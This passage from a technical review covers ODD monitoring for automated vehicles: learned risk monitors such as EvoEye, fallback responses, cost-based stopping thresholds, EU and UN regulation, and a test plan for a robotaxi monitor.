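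A yes-or-no classifier also doesn't show how much data supports its answer. In *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring*, Skurka, Junges and colleagues (2026) instead learn a model of how the system moves between states, some of which the monitor cannot observe directly. The monitor uses the observations so far to estimate which states the system is likely to be in and how probable a violation is within a set number of steps.

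For each move between states, the model stores a range of probabilities instead of a single figure. Suppose that simulations have visited some state three times and that none of those visits led to a crash. Simple counting puts the chance of a crash at 0%. If the model starts with a range of 1% to 99% and gives it the weight of two earlier visits, the upper end is now

(2 × 0.99 + 0) / (2 + 3) ≈ 40%

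After 300 visits with three crashes, it would be about 1.6%. The monitor uses the values within these ranges that give the highest risk, so its estimates are conservative for rare states and become less so as data accumulate. To save simulation time, the method runs more simulations near observations where the gap between the highest and lowest possible risk is still wide.

Skurka and colleagues compared the method with the best possible monitor on several simulated systems, including an aircraft landing on a runway with ground traffic and two robots that must not collide. In one robot test, a model that used single probabilities underestimated the risk for almost half of the observation sequences. The model that used probability ranges almost always overestimated it, which is the safer error. It was also more accurate than two methods that learned directly from observations without a model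 of the system.

The results were much weaker for larger systems. With 10,760 states, every method's estimates were far from the ideal, perhaps because violations were so rare, and a test with 21,520 states did not finish within 12 hours. The proof that the model converges on the right answer assumes that its developers have listed the right states. When the researchers withheld some variables from the learner in a simple board game, the cautious monitor sometimes underestimated the risk.

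### Predicting collisions from the driving system's own data

*EvoEye* (Cheng, Briand and Xie, 2026) applies learned prediction to a complete ADS, Baidu's Apollo, in the driving simulator CARLA. The monitor reads the messages passed between Apollo's modules. These messages contain the detected objects, their predicted paths, the planned path and the control commands. A small neural network combines the last five sets of messages, covering a quarter of a second, to score the risk of a collision within three seconds. This takes 2.5 milliseconds on an ordinary processor.

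The monitor's errors also determine which scenarios are simulated next. After every 20 new simulations, the software retrains the monitor and recalculates its average error on each scenario so far. The software then creates new scenarios, mostly close to those where the errors are large or vary sharply between similar cases, and otherwise at random. This training takes place in simulation before deployment, and the monitor does not change while the vehicle is driving.

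Cheng and colleagues tested a motorway, where six other vehicles overtook, cut in or braked suddenly, and a junction without protected turns, where five vehicles crossed or merged. The comparison included two established safety measures. Time to collision is the gap to another vehicle divided by the closing speed, and Responsibility-Sensitive Safety is a set of formulas for safe distances. The comparison also included an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce messages from safe driving and flags those it reproduces badly. The researchers set each method's threshold to flag about 5% of safe moments in a separate set of runs.

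| Method | Unsafe moments detected, motorway | Unsafe moments detected, junction |
|---|---|---|
| Time to collision | 0% | 35.0% |
| Responsibility-Sensitive Safety | 0% | 2.0% |
| Autoencoder | 11.1% | 23.4% |
| EvoEye, initial training only | 48.9% | 64.8% |
| With six more hours of random scenarios | 42.6% | 69.5% |
| With six more hours of searching for crashes | 39.9% | 65.8% |
| With six more hours aimed at its own errors | 56.4% | 75.0% |

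Aiming new simulations at the monitor's errors worked better than collecting more data or more examples of crashes. On the motorway, both alternatives made the monitor detect fewer unsafe moments.

Before the extra training, EvoEye raised an alert in all 25 motorway test runs that ended in a collision, with a median warning time of 4.2 seconds. A vehicle at 100 km/h travels 117 metres in that time, which is just short of the robotaxi's stopping distance, though a car that cuts in is usually moving in the same direction, which leaves more room to brake. At the junction, EvoEye raised an alert in 98 of the 99 runs that ended in a collision, with a median warning time of 2.8 seconds.

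The false alarms make these figures less impressive. Apollo sends 20 sets of messages a second, so flagging 5% of safe moments means one false alert a second on average. The published precision implies that EvoEye raised at least one alert in about 42 of the 50 motorway runs that ended safely. A monitor that raises alerts in most runs will do so before most crashes, even if only by chance. At least half of the motorway warnings came more than three seconds before the collision, earlier than the period EvoEye was trained to recognise, so some may have been false alarms that happened to precede a crash. A stricter setting, meant to flag 1% of safe moments and requiring three alerts in a row, reduced the number of safe runs with a needless alert to about 19 of 50, but EvoEye then missed 9 of the 25 collisions.

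EvoEye also depends on the system belief. If Apollo's perception misses a car, that car is missing from the messages to the planner. The monitor may still pick up indirect signs, such as an object that appears and disappears, but it has no independent estimate of what is on the road. A version that used only the perception messages achieved most of the full monitor's performance, which suggests that perception errors would strongly affect the monitor.

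### Two different predictions

The Bayesian forecast predicts that a written condition will fail, while EvoEye predicts that the vehicle will collide, and either event can happen without the other.

| Situation | Will a written condition fail? | Will the robotaxi behave unsafely? |
|---|---|---|
| Fog reduces visibility to 140 m on an empty road | Yes | Probably not |
| A car cuts in sharply on a clear, dry day | No | Possibly |
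| Ice forms on a bridge, and the ODD does not mention ice | No | Quite possibly |
| Water lies across the lane ahead, and the cameras miss it | Yes | Probably |

There is a good case for predicting behaviour, since the purpose of monitoring is to prevent crashes. Prediction can cover dangers that the developers forgot to write down, such as the ice. The runway experiment by Dario and colleagues showed that a written ODD can also be a poor guide to a model's errors. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guerin et al., 2022) found that good results at detecting unfamiliar inputs can likewise give a false impression of safety. It recommends judging monitors by how well they reject the model's wrong predictions.

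Cluitmans defines the ODD itself by behaviour. Under the definition he adopts from the 2022 framework, a sequence of observations belongs to the ODD if no possible continuation breaks the safety rule within the prediction horizon. A strict reading excludes any situation with even a 0.1% chance of a crash, and Cluitmans accepts that a practical monitor would have to tolerate some risk.

If this definition replaced the written one, the ODD would no longer be a commitment that developers make before the vehicle drives, and regulators could not easily check it. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* notes that many fields require a description of the operating conditions before they certify an AI-based system, even though such descriptions are often incomplete. California's regulator, for example, could not have written its motorway ban on Waymo as a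 limit on a collision score.

A behavioural score also gives the vehicle less information for choosing a response. A forecast that visibility will fall below 150 metres suggests leaving the motorway before the fog, whereas a high collision score may not indicate the cause of the risk. The score also gives less warning, because a weather report can cover the next several kilometres but EvoEye predicts only three seconds ahead. Finally, the score is specific to one version of the driving software. After an update changes how the vehicle brakes or plans, the developers must retest the monitor and perhaps retrain it, while the 150-metre limit still means the same thing.

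The robotaxi's developers could use both methods, as long as a low collision score never overrides a forecast that one of the ODD's written conditions will fail. The learned monitor would add protection against dangers the ODD doesn't cover, but it would also raise false alarms of its own.

### From the simulator to the road

The simulations vary widely in realism. Ríos Insua and colleagues used a row of cells. Cluitmans used a simulator in which colliding cars passed through each other until he added a rule to stop them. Cheng and colleagues ran Apollo's whole chain from simulated sensors to controls, so their results include perception errors that many earlier tests left out. But they varied only the traffic, not the weather, so their results don't show that EvoEye would work in fog or heavy rain.

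False-alarm rates can change even within one simulator. Cheng and colleagues chose EvoEye's motorway threshold to flag 5% of safe moments, but the published figures imply that it flagged about 7% of them in the test runs. The rate could change much more on a real road, with different sensors and drivers.

Collisions were also far more common in these tests than on the road, because the researchers chose dangerous situations. A third of the motorway test runs ended in one. If only one run in 10,000 did, and EvoEye still alerted in 84% of safe runs, about one alert in 8,400 would come before a collision. Ordinary traffic is calmer, so EvoEye would probably alert in a smaller share of safe runs, but that share would have to fall to about 0.01% for even half the alerts to precede a collision. The advantage of targeted training over random training may well carry over to the road, but the detection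 and false-alarm rates probably won't.

Forecasts of written conditions are easier to check on real roads, because checking them does not require a crash. If the robotaxi forecasts an 8% chance that visibility will be below 150 metres in five seconds, it can measure the visibility five seconds later. Over thousands of such forecasts, about 8% should be followed by an exit. Developers can collect these results on ordinary drives by running the forecast without letting it control the vehicle, since a robotaxi that stopped short of the fog could not measure the visibility inside it.

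## Choosing what the vehicle does with the verdict

Given an 8% chance that visibility will fall below 150 metres, the motorway robotaxi still has to choose what to do. It could slow down, take the next exit or pull over, and each choice has different drawbacks if the forecast turns out to be wrong.

### From refusing a trip to pausing a fleet

The table lists the responses from mildest to strongest. It separates the verdict on the conditions from a mismatch between the independent estimate and the ADS's own.

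| Response | Verdict on the conditions | Mismatch | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse activation | Outside or undetermined before the trip | Any that nobody has explained | Works only before departure |
| Slow down | Inside with a shrinking margin, or briefly undetermined | The values differ, but both verdicts are "inside" | Does not clear fog or stop rain |
| Reroute | Inside now, with an exit from the ODD forecast ahead | The ADS's map lacks a reported closure | Needs a junction before the problem |
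| Ask a remote operator | Undetermined, and a person could settle it from the images | Suspected false exit | Depends on a data link |
| Hand over to a driver, where there is one | Outside soon, with several seconds to spare | Suspected missed exit that is not yet urgent | The driver may be distracted |
| Perform a minimal risk manoeuvre | Outside, with no time for a milder response | Suspected missed exit | The stopping place may be dangerous |
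| Pause the fleet | Outside, or soon to be, across a whole region | The same mismatch in several vehicles | Cancels trips that would have gone well |

When the monitor detects a possible ODD exit that the ADS has missed, it needs the authority to start a fallback, because the ADS will not start one. Developers can easily overlook this link between detecting an exit and acting on it. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) sets out a safety argument for driverless lorries that must not operate in heavy snow. The original template claimed that the lorry measures each condition correctly and recognises an exit. The paper adds a claim that recognising an exit triggers the fallback manoeuvre, and treats the lack of this claim as a flaw in the template. Waymo's taxi in San Antonio would not have met this claim, because it detected possible flood water and drove on.

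When the ADS is mistaken about its conditions, the monitor also needs something else to carry out the stop. An ADS that has mistaken standing water for wet tarmac may plan a route to the hard shoulder straight through the water. Czarnecki's lecture slides, *Safety Assurance of Automated Driving Systems*, show a design with two channels, one for the full driving function and one for a minimal fallback, each with its own monitor. The standard ISO 23793-1 instead treats the minimal risk manoeuvre as a function of the ADS, not of a dedicated system. That saves hardware and suits ODD exits that the ADS recognises, but it is poorly suited to those the ADS misses.

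In a suspected false exit, the monitor should not overrule the ADS's decision to stop, because the ADS may have detected ice or some other danger that the ODD does not mention. A remote operator can look at the camera images and decide whether to continue the trip.

Asking a remote operator to drive is riskier than asking for an opinion. Brettin, Salem and colleagues (2026), in *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability*, describe a vehicle that reaches roadworks outside its ODD and calls an operator to guide it through. If the link fails halfway, the operator loses control, and the ADS is not designed to take over there. Braking in a straight line is not a safe default either. Some of the same researchers had earlier simulated a remotely driven car doing this on a city street with another vehicle behind it, and judged the strategy unsafe under their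 assumptions. The 2026 paper proposes allowing remote driving only where the vehicle can complete a minimal risk manoeuvre without the link, using a system built for that purpose.

### Slowing down when conditions change

Slowing down helps when the danger depends on speed, but it takes time. Fraunhofer's *Safety Implications of transitioning through ODDs* considers a car following another on a motorway when the weather changes. A gap that was safe on a dry road may be too short in rain. The paper sets one threshold for braking capacity, in case the car in front brakes hard, and another for the time the vehicle needs to restore a safe gap. These thresholds determine whether the vehicle may continue or must perform a minimal risk manoeuvre. If the robotaxi needs 10 more metres and drops back at 2 m/s, restoring the gap takes five seconds, which its developers can compare with the time threshold.

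In an earlier study, *SOTIF risk mitigation based on unified ODD monitoring for autonomous vehicles*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2022) implemented this idea by combining monitors for weather, traffic rules and road surface. SOTIF, the safety of the intended functionality, concerns hazards caused by a system's limited performance rather than by a fault. Each monitor sends the planner a target or a constraint, such as a maximum speed, so developers do not have to rebuild the planner for every new condition.

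The weather monitor finds the speed at which the safe stopping distance equals the distance at which the lidar can detect an object:

*vρ* + ½*ρ*²*a* + (*v* + *ρa*)² / (2*μg*) = detection distance

Here *v* is the speed, *ρ* the response time, *a* the greatest acceleration during that time, *μ* the road's friction and *g* the acceleration due to gravity. The monitor also calculates the speed at which the tyres would start to float on water, and uses the lower of the two speeds.

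| Rain (mm/h) | Lidar detection distance | Friction | Speed limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 174 m | 0.80 | 60 km/h |
| 2.5 | 90 m | 0.41 | 41 km/h |
| 8 | 105 m | 0.378 | 43 km/h |
| 16 | 120 m | 0.348 | 47 km/h |

Once it is raining, the limit rises as the rain gets heavier. The cause is the detection distance, which Yu and colleagues derived from lidar reflections off a wet car 40 metres away. Those reflections were weakest in the lightest rain, perhaps because of how water lay on the car that day. This evidence does not justify allowing a higher speed in a downpour. A developer could add a rule that more rain never raises the limit.

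In the simulated weather test, a car accelerated from 15 km/h towards a target of 51 km/h, which was 85% of the speed limit in dry weather. Light rain began after ten seconds and cut the limit to about 42 km/h, so the car slowed towards roughly 36 km/h. In the traffic-rule test, the car met an oncoming vehicle on a road without a centre line. It kept right with the monitor on, as Chinese law requires, but swerved left without it. In the road-surface test, lidar data from a real car revealed a bump, and the monitor moved the target path 3.5 metres sideways and cut the target speed by 40%.

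These tests show that a planner can use such outputs, but not how often the monitor would be wrong, because the study reports one run of each kind and never gives the car a false rainfall figure. An oncoming car and a bump are also events that most vehicles should handle inside their ODD. Yu and colleagues leave more complex scenarios and further road tests to later work.

### Shrinking the permitted domain after a failure

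Colwell and colleagues proposed the restricted operational domain in 2018 for vehicles with reduced abilities. Colwell, in *Runtime Restriction of the Operational Design Domain*, a thesis from the same year, gives the aim as preserving as much of the vehicle's function as possible after a failure. The software holds a copy of the ODD and tightens it to match what the vehicle can still do. The design has four parts:

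1. **Health monitors** check the vehicle's systems and report failures.
2. **A manager** converts those reports into a smaller permitted domain.
3. **A monitor** checks whether the vehicle is operating within that domain.
4. **A supervisor** selects the operating mode, such as an emergency manoeuvre.

Suppose the robotaxi's long-range lidar fails in scene A, where it is travelling at 95 km/h in rain of 6 mm/h with visibility of 400 metres. The health monitors report the failure. According to the developers' tests, the remaining sensors can detect a stopped car 90 metres ahead in rain of up to 5 mm/h. From 80 km/h the robotaxi needs about 84 metres to stop, so the manager lowers the speed limit to 80 km/h and the rain limit to 5 mm/h:

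Inside restricted domain = (*v* ≤ 80) ∧ (*r* ≤ 5) ∧ (*d* ≥ 150) ∧ ¬*w* ∧ *m* ∧ *o*

Two of the monitor's conditions are now false. Braking gently at 2 m/s² corrects the speed in about two seconds, but the vehicle cannot change the rain, so the supervisor selects a minimal risk manoeuvre. In rain of 3 mm/h, the supervisor could have let the robotaxi continue at 80 km/h. The weather is within the original ODD in both cases, so a monitor that used only the original limits would have returned "inside" throughout.

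Colwell tested the design with a proof of concept on the University of Waterloo's research vehicle. Nolte and colleagues note in their review that the 2018 paper left it to future work to make the driving software use the monitoring results. The supervisor could choose a mode, but the planner did not yet use the tighter limits when choosing a lane or route. Nolte and colleagues want the planner to do this and also want a separate fallback, because a tactical decision can take seconds and some failures leave less time. The robotaxi in the example is driving faster than its remaining sensors allow until it slows down.

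The design also depends on the health monitors. If dirt halves the lidar's range and the monitors do not detect it, the manager will not adjust the limits to match.

In *Adaptive Operational Design Domain*, Mut, Sauter and colleagues propose that software work out the new limits while the vehicle is driving. In their example, a vehicle with a partial brake failure could lower its top speed or keep a larger gap. If braking fell from 4 to 2 m/s², the robotaxi would have to drive at about 81 km/h or less to be able to stop within its 150-metre visibility limit. If the software cannot find suitable limits in time, the vehicle may still have to perform a minimal risk manoeuvre.

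The two-page proposal by Mut and colleagues reports no test. Calculating limits while the vehicle is driving is more flexible than preparing a few restricted domains in advance, but engineers can test every domain beforehand only with the second approach. Brettin and colleagues describe a related idea from Koopman and colleagues, who divide an ODD into smaller parts, each with its own driving behaviour, such as slower driving on ice.

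### Working back from the ODD to the fallback

The manager can offer a degraded mode only if the vehicle still has the equipment for it. Ferreira and Fallahi (2026), in *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture*, determine what equipment is needed from the operating conditions, the possible faults and whether the developers want the vehicle to drive on in a degraded mode or come to a controlled stop after each fault. The same radar failure therefore requires more backup equipment in a vehicle that must finish its trip than in one that only has to stop.

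They set a minimum performance for each ability, relative to the fault-free vehicle. Perception must retain 70% for degraded driving and 50% for a stop, while control must retain 90% and 80%, respectively. Monitoring and fallback functions must remain at 100% in both cases. A design must meet these levels overall and in each direction around the vehicle, since a good rear radar cannot detect a car ahead.

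Ferreira and Fallahi applied the method to an invented vehicle with 18 main components, including eight sensors, in conditions such as city driving in rain and in fog. The vehicle passed the overall check but failed the directional check in six cases. It did worst at judging the speed of objects ahead in fog after its radars had failed. The researchers then had the vehicle either drive on or stop after each of five kinds of sensor fault, and tested all 32 combinations of these responses. The design passed with only four of them. The least restrictive made the vehicle stop after a failure of its cameras, lidars or radars.

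The result shows that a developer cannot decide on a degraded mode after finalizing the hardware. The performance figures are synthetic, however, so they do not show which sensors a real vehicle could do without. The cost model also leaves out towing, interrupted trips and idle vehicles, so it understates the cost of a design that makes the vehicle stop often.

Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, suggest excluding a stretch of road from the ODD if a fallback manoeuvre there would end in an unacceptably dangerous position, even if the ADS can drive that stretch well. For the robotaxi, this might rule out a long bridge without a hard shoulder.

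### A rule for when to stop

A response also needs a threshold. Let *p* be the probability that the robotaxi is outside its ODD, given everything the monitor has measured. A needless stop costs *C*(stop), and driving on outside the ODD costs *C*(out) more than stopping would have done. The expected costs of error are:

- if the robotaxi stops: (1 − *p*) × *C*(stop)
- if it continues: *p* × *C*(out)

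Stopping is cheaper when *p* × *C*(out) is greater than (1 − *p*) × *C*(stop), which rearranges to

*p* > *C*(stop) / (*C*(stop) + *C*(out))

*Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) gives the same threshold for any yes-or-no classifier and credits the reasoning to Elkan. If *C*(out) is 200 times *C*(stop), the robotaxi should stop when *p* exceeds 1/201, or about 0.5%.

Any threshold implies a ratio of *C*(out) to *C*(stop), even if its developers didn't choose one. When the robotaxi's developers earlier required 95% confidence for visibility, they accepted a 5% risk, which would be right only if *C*(out) were 19 times *C*(stop). At a ratio of 200, the required visibility reading rises from 183 to about 202 metres.

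The ratio of 200 is an assumption, and the real ratio would be hard to estimate because *C*(out) depends on how far outside the ODD the vehicle is. For example, visibility of 140 metres is much less dangerous than visibility of 40 metres. The probability also has to be realistic. Sun's *Operational Design Domain Monitoring and Augmentation for Autonomous Driving* uses failure rates from testing as starting probabilities, then combines them with evidence from the road in a Bayesian model. If the probabilities are unreliable, developers can instead try many thresholds on recorded drives and keep the one with the lowest total cost.

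The rule so far offers only two choices. Suppose that slowing down needlessly costs a fifth as much as stopping needlessly, and that slowing down outside the ODD removes three-quarters of the extra cost of driving on. With *C*(stop) as one unit, the expected costs are:

| Action | Expected cost | Cheapest when *p* is |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | 200*p* | Below 0.13% |
| Slow down | 0.2(1 − *p*) + 50*p* | 0.13% to 1.6% |
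| Stop | 1 − *p* | Above 1.6% |

The milder response raises the stopping threshold from 0.5% to 1.6%, and the robotaxi starts to act at a lower probability than before.

### Why most alarms can be false and still justify a stop

Suppose that the robotaxi is outside its ODD in one check out of 1,000. Its monitor detects 99% of these cases and raises a false alarm in 1% of the others. In a million checks, the results would be:

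| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside the ODD | 990 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Inside the ODD | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
| Total | 10,980 | 989,020 | 1,000,000 |

Of the 10,980 alarms, 990 are correct, or about 9%. The share is low because there are far more opportunities for a false alarm than for a correct one. Even so, 9% is far above the 0.5% threshold, so the robotaxi should stop. In the cost units above, stopping at every alarm comes to about 12,000 units per million checks, mostly from needless stops, compared with 200,000 for never stopping.

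The conclusion depends on the cost ratio and on how common exits are. *Optimal Alarms for Vehicular Collision Detection* (2017) gives the example of treating an unnoticed collision as ten times as bad as a false alarm. That ratio would raise the stopping threshold to 9.1%, just above the probability of an exit after the robotaxi's alarm. At the original ratio of 200, a single alarm would no longer justify a stop if exits occurred in fewer than about one check in 20,000.

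Even the right decision can be impractical in service. If the monitor checks once a minute, the robotaxi will stop needlessly about every 100 minutes, which passengers would not tolerate for long. Adding a second check is a better remedy than raising the threshold, which an operator might be tempted to do. If the second check has the same error rates as the first and its errors are independent, an exit has occurred about 91% of the time when both raise an alarm. If the second check raises no alarm, the probability of an exit returns to one in 1,000 and the robotaxi can continue.

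Stopping only after two alarms would cut the loss per million checks from about 12,000 units to about 4,100, if the delay between the checks adds no loss. The robotaxi can reduce the loss from that delay by slowing down while it waits. The reduction from requiring two alarms would be much smaller if both checks used cameras behind the same dirty cover.

The rule can conflict with the cautious treatment of missing values. If the visibility reading disappears on a clear day, the probability of an exit may still be one in 1,000, and the rule would let the robotaxi continue. But readings may well disappear more often in bad weather, in which case a missing reading makes an exit more probable. The developers could allow the robotaxi to slow down and wait a few seconds for the reading to return, then treat the vehicle as outside its ODD if it is still missing.

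### Where the vehicle stops, and how many stop at once

Kröger and Brettin stress that a minimal risk condition is only the least risky state available and may still be too dangerous. They regard stopping in a motorway lane as generally unsafe because other vehicles approach so fast. A hard shoulder is usually the least dangerous place to stop, and stopping on a city street is less dangerous because speeds are lower.

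A dangerous stopping place raises *C*(stop), the cost of a needless stop, and lowers *C*(out), because stopping then brings less benefit when the robotaxi is outside its ODD. Let *s* be the cost of stopping in a particular place, whether or not the stop was necessary, and let driving on outside the ODD cost 201 units in total. Then *C*(stop) is *s* and *C*(out) is 201 − *s*, so the threshold is *s*/201.

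| Decision | Cost *s* | Stop when *p* exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse a trip at the depot | 0.1 | 0.05% |
| Stop on the hard shoulder | 1 | 0.5% |
| Stop in a motorway lane | 20 | 10% |

An alarm with a 9% chance of being right would justify a stop on the shoulder but not in the lane. If there is no shoulder alongside, the robotaxi should slow down and continue to a safer place.

Once the vehicle has stopped, a remote operator still has to choose between leaving it where it is, returning it to traffic and moving it slowly to a better place. Kröger and Brettin collected nearly 30 reasons for a minimal risk manoeuvre and, with a small group of experts, worked through what could follow in five cases. Moving the vehicle can make matters worse if the connection to the operator drops or a faulty vehicle swerves into the next lane. Even a vehicle on the shoulder that is fit to drive again may be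 safer waiting there than rejoining fast traffic. In some of the cases, the vehicle would have driven on in breach of traffic rules or its own design, so Kröger and Brettin ask whether it needs continuous monitoring from outside.

Their analysis covers private cars, but they note that the shoulder might not have room for a whole fleet. Suppose a faulty weather feed makes 500 robotaxis stop at once. If each needs ten minutes of an operator's attention and 20 operators are on duty, the last will wait more than four hours. One of Waymo's stranded taxis in San Francisco took half an hour to move. If crowding raises the harm of each stop from one unit to four, the stopping threshold rises from 0.5% to 2%.

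A fleet operator can still act on a much weaker warning by keeping parked vehicles off the road, because refusing a trip does so little harm. If there is a 1% chance that a storm will take the robotaxis outside their ODD, the operator should refuse new trips but let vehicles already on the motorway continue at lower speed to the next exit. If the probability then passes 2%, those vehicles should pull over, preferably spread out along the route so that they do not fill the same stretch of shoulder.

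## Testing a monitor and judging the evidence for it

The robotaxi's developers need to know how often the monitor is wrong to set a sensible threshold for stopping. In Europe they also have to convince an approval authority, which must certify a type of vehicle before the manufacturer may sell it.

### What European law requires

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) covers fully automated vehicles that operate in a predefined area, on a predefined route or in car parks. Point 3 of its Annex II deals with the limits of the ODD. The ADS must:

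- recognise the conditions and boundaries of its ODD;
- determine whether the conditions for activation hold;
- detect and respond when one or more conditions fail;
- anticipate exits.

When the ADS reaches a boundary, it must perform a minimal risk manoeuvre and warn the operator, if there is one. Point 3 lists no other driving response at the boundary. Anticipating the boundary matters for comfort as well as safety, because the ADS can still slow down or leave the motorway before reaching it.

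The manufacturer sets the limits, but the regulation lists conditions that the ADS has to recognise.

| Condition in the regulation | Nearest term in the robotaxi's formula |
|---|---|
| Rain and snow | Rainfall; nothing for snow |
| Time of day | None |
| Light intensity | None |
| Fog and mist | Visibility |
| Road and lane markings | None |
| Road category | Mapped motorway |
| Geographical area, where applicable | Mapped motorway |

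Read literally, the regulation would also require the robotaxi's ADS to recognise snow, darkness and worn lane markings, so its six conditions are not enough. The list in Annex II omits standing water and closed roads, which led to most of Waymo's recalls and suspensions in 2026. A manufacturer can add them, since the list is not exhaustive. Roadworks appear elsewhere in the annex, among the objects and events that the ADS must handle inside its ODD. A vehicle that drives into a work zone can therefore breach the regulation without leaving its ODD.

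The current consolidated version dates from 24 March 2026, when *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) took effect. The amendment left Annex II unchanged, so all the duties in point 3 still apply. It added an annex on automated valet parking, which lets a trip continue at once if the vehicle only appeared to leave its ODD, for example because of a brief positioning error, and the system then confirms that it is inside. The rule sets no time limit for that confirmation. At 30 km/h, the maximum speed for valet parking, a car travels about 17 metres if the system takes two seconds to confirm its position.

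An approval authority checks all this mainly through the manufacturer's own evidence. Ciuffo, Reich and colleagues (2025) explain in *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426* that the authority assesses the coverage and robustness of the manufacturer's tests, samples the evidence and runs some tests itself, including scenarios in which the ADS reaches the boundary of its ODD. They go through the regulation point by point but give no guidance on point 3, so an assessor has to decide how well the ADS must recognise a boundary.

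### The UN rules adopted in June 2026

Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted new rules for automated driving on 24 June 2026. The rules are UN Regulation No. 185, for countries that recognise one another's vehicle approvals, and Global Technical Regulation No. 26, which also covers countries that do not, such as the United States.

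Neither regulation applies automatically. Regulation No. 185 will enter into force around 30 January 2027 unless more than a fifth of countries object within the six months allowed by a United Nations (2026) notice dated 30 July. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* said the rules were expected to enter into force sooner, in about a month. The global technical regulation takes effect only through each country's own procedures, and a country may decline to adopt it if it gives its reasons in writing, according to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026).

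Under both sets of rules, a manufacturer needs a safety management system, credible tests and a safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the ADS poses no unreasonable risk). It must also monitor the vehicles in service. According to UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a co-chair of the drafting group told the World Forum that the rules depend more on these elements than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. This approach suits ODD monitoring, because no standard test could cover every manufacturer's limits. But it also lets the manufacturer propose much of the standard that the authority will use to judge the monitor.

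The UN duty closest to the EU's concerns what happens after a vehicle exits its ODD. The UN rules distinguish features that can hand over to a person from features that cannot. SAE's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), a proposal for the guidance accompanying those rules, states that after an ODD exit both kinds of features must aim to stop the vehicle in a safe location and comply with traffic rules. The UN texts call the resulting state a "mitigated risk condition" rather than a minimal risk condition.

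According to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation, the UK pointed out in September that some requirements in Regulation No. 185 have no provision for assessing them, and that some of its assessment provisions don't correspond to any requirement.

#### Operation outside the ODD

UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* also records a compromise on what counts as operating outside the ODD. The draft lists several cases, and the compromise adds an "or" between two of them, so that either alone is enough. It refers to an ADS feature that "activates", where an earlier draft had "accepts activation", and replaces "violation" with "failure to meet the ODD conditions".

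These small changes help anyone who has to count ODD exits. "Activates" describes an event that engineers can find in a log. "Failure to meet the ODD conditions" describes the road and the weather, whereas "violation" suggests that somebody broke a rule. The neutral wording therefore fits both the exits that the ADS missed and those it recognised.

The guidance is still a draft. The World Forum may adopt it in March 2027, according to UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

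### A test plan for the robotaxi

None of these rules specifies which scenes the robotaxi's developers should run. A reasonable plan starts with tests of single limits and ends with cases in which engineers deliberately cause the ADS to err.

| Test | What the engineers do | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides of one limit | Set rainfall to 8 and then 12 mm/h; keep the other conditions within limits | Inside, then outside |
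| Combined conditions | 9 mm/h of rain, 250 m visibility and 100 km/h, at night | Inside |
| Slow change | Reduce visibility from 250 to 90 m over ten minutes | Undetermined, then outside, without flickering |
| Sudden change | Raise rainfall from 4 to 20 mm/h in one second | Outside within the permitted delay |
| Blinded sensor | Spray the camera cover in clear air | Visibility undetermined, unless another sensor can measure it |
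| False data | Freeze the weather feed at 1 mm/h while 12 mm/h falls | Outside, or an unconfirmed comparison |
| Missing data | Stop the road-status messages for two minutes | Road status unknown after one minute |
| Forced missed exit | 12 mm/h of rain; overwrite the ADS's estimate with 6 | Suspected missed exit, and a fallback |
| Forced false exit | 6 mm/h of rain; overwrite the ADS's estimate with 12 | Suspected false exit; the monitor does not prevent the stop |

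Seven scenes are enough to check the logic of the formula. All six conditions hold in one scene, and only one condition fails in each of the others, a different one each time. Because the formula joins the conditions with "and", the monitor should return "outside" whenever one fails. If it does not, the software is not checking that condition properly. A simulator can also easily run all 64 combinations of true and false.

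The seven scenes do not show whether the sensors can measure the conditions, so the plan includes rain at night close to the limit. The scenes also need to be a sensible distance from the limit. At a true visibility of 155 metres, the monitor gets the 183-metre reading it needs to return "inside" only about 8% of the time, so the result of a test there depends mostly on measurement noise. At 210 metres, it gets that reading 91% of the time. The developers should test at both visibilities but expect a clear result only at 210 metres.

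Engineers can overwrite the ADS's estimate to create a mismatch without waiting for a real perception failure. This tests the comparison and the response but bypasses the sensors, so it cannot replace a test in real rain. They can create a different mismatch by leaving the estimates alone and locking the flag that permits automated mode in the on state. The ADS then detects water across the lane but keeps driving, much as Waymo's taxi did in San Antonio.

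In the EU's assessment, the authority similarly feeds false output signals into the system to simulate a fault in "any individual unit", as Ciuffo and colleagues quote the regulation. Water on a cover shared by two cameras affects more than one unit, so the developers should add tests that disturb everything behind the cover at once. They should also give the ADS and the monitor the same wrong rainfall figure. The monitor cannot pass that test, but the engineers will learn whether anything else, such as a remote operator or a fleet-wide weather warning, would stop the vehicle.

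### Missed exits, false exits and delay

The plan produces a pile of individual results, and three measures are enough to summarise them:

missed-exit rate = exits not recognised within a deadline / all exits

false-exit rate = false exits / hours spent inside the ODD

detection delay = time of recognition − time of exit

The definition should include the deadline because it is of little use for the ADS to recognise an exit a minute late. The deadline can match the waiting times for reporting a disagreement, which are ten seconds for rain and half a second for standing water.

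An average delay on its own can be misleading. Suppose the robotaxi leaves its ODD ten times. The ADS recognises eight exits after one second and one after nine seconds, and never recognises the last. The average delay for the nine recognised exits is 1.9 seconds, well within a five-second deadline. But the ADS missed that deadline on two of the ten exits, so the missed-exit rate is 20%. The average leaves out the unrecognised exit because it has no delay.

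The developers should report the missed-exit and false-exit rates for the same software at the same settings, because a monitor that always returned "outside" would have a missed-exit rate of zero. They also need a rule for counting undetermined verdicts. The robotaxi treats these as outside its ODD, so on a clear road each one has the same effect as a false exit. Leaving them out could make a monitor that often returns them look precise.

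Testers should report each rate both for the ADS alone and for the ADS with its monitor. The difference between the two missed-exit rates is the monitor's contribution.

### Who supplies the true conditions

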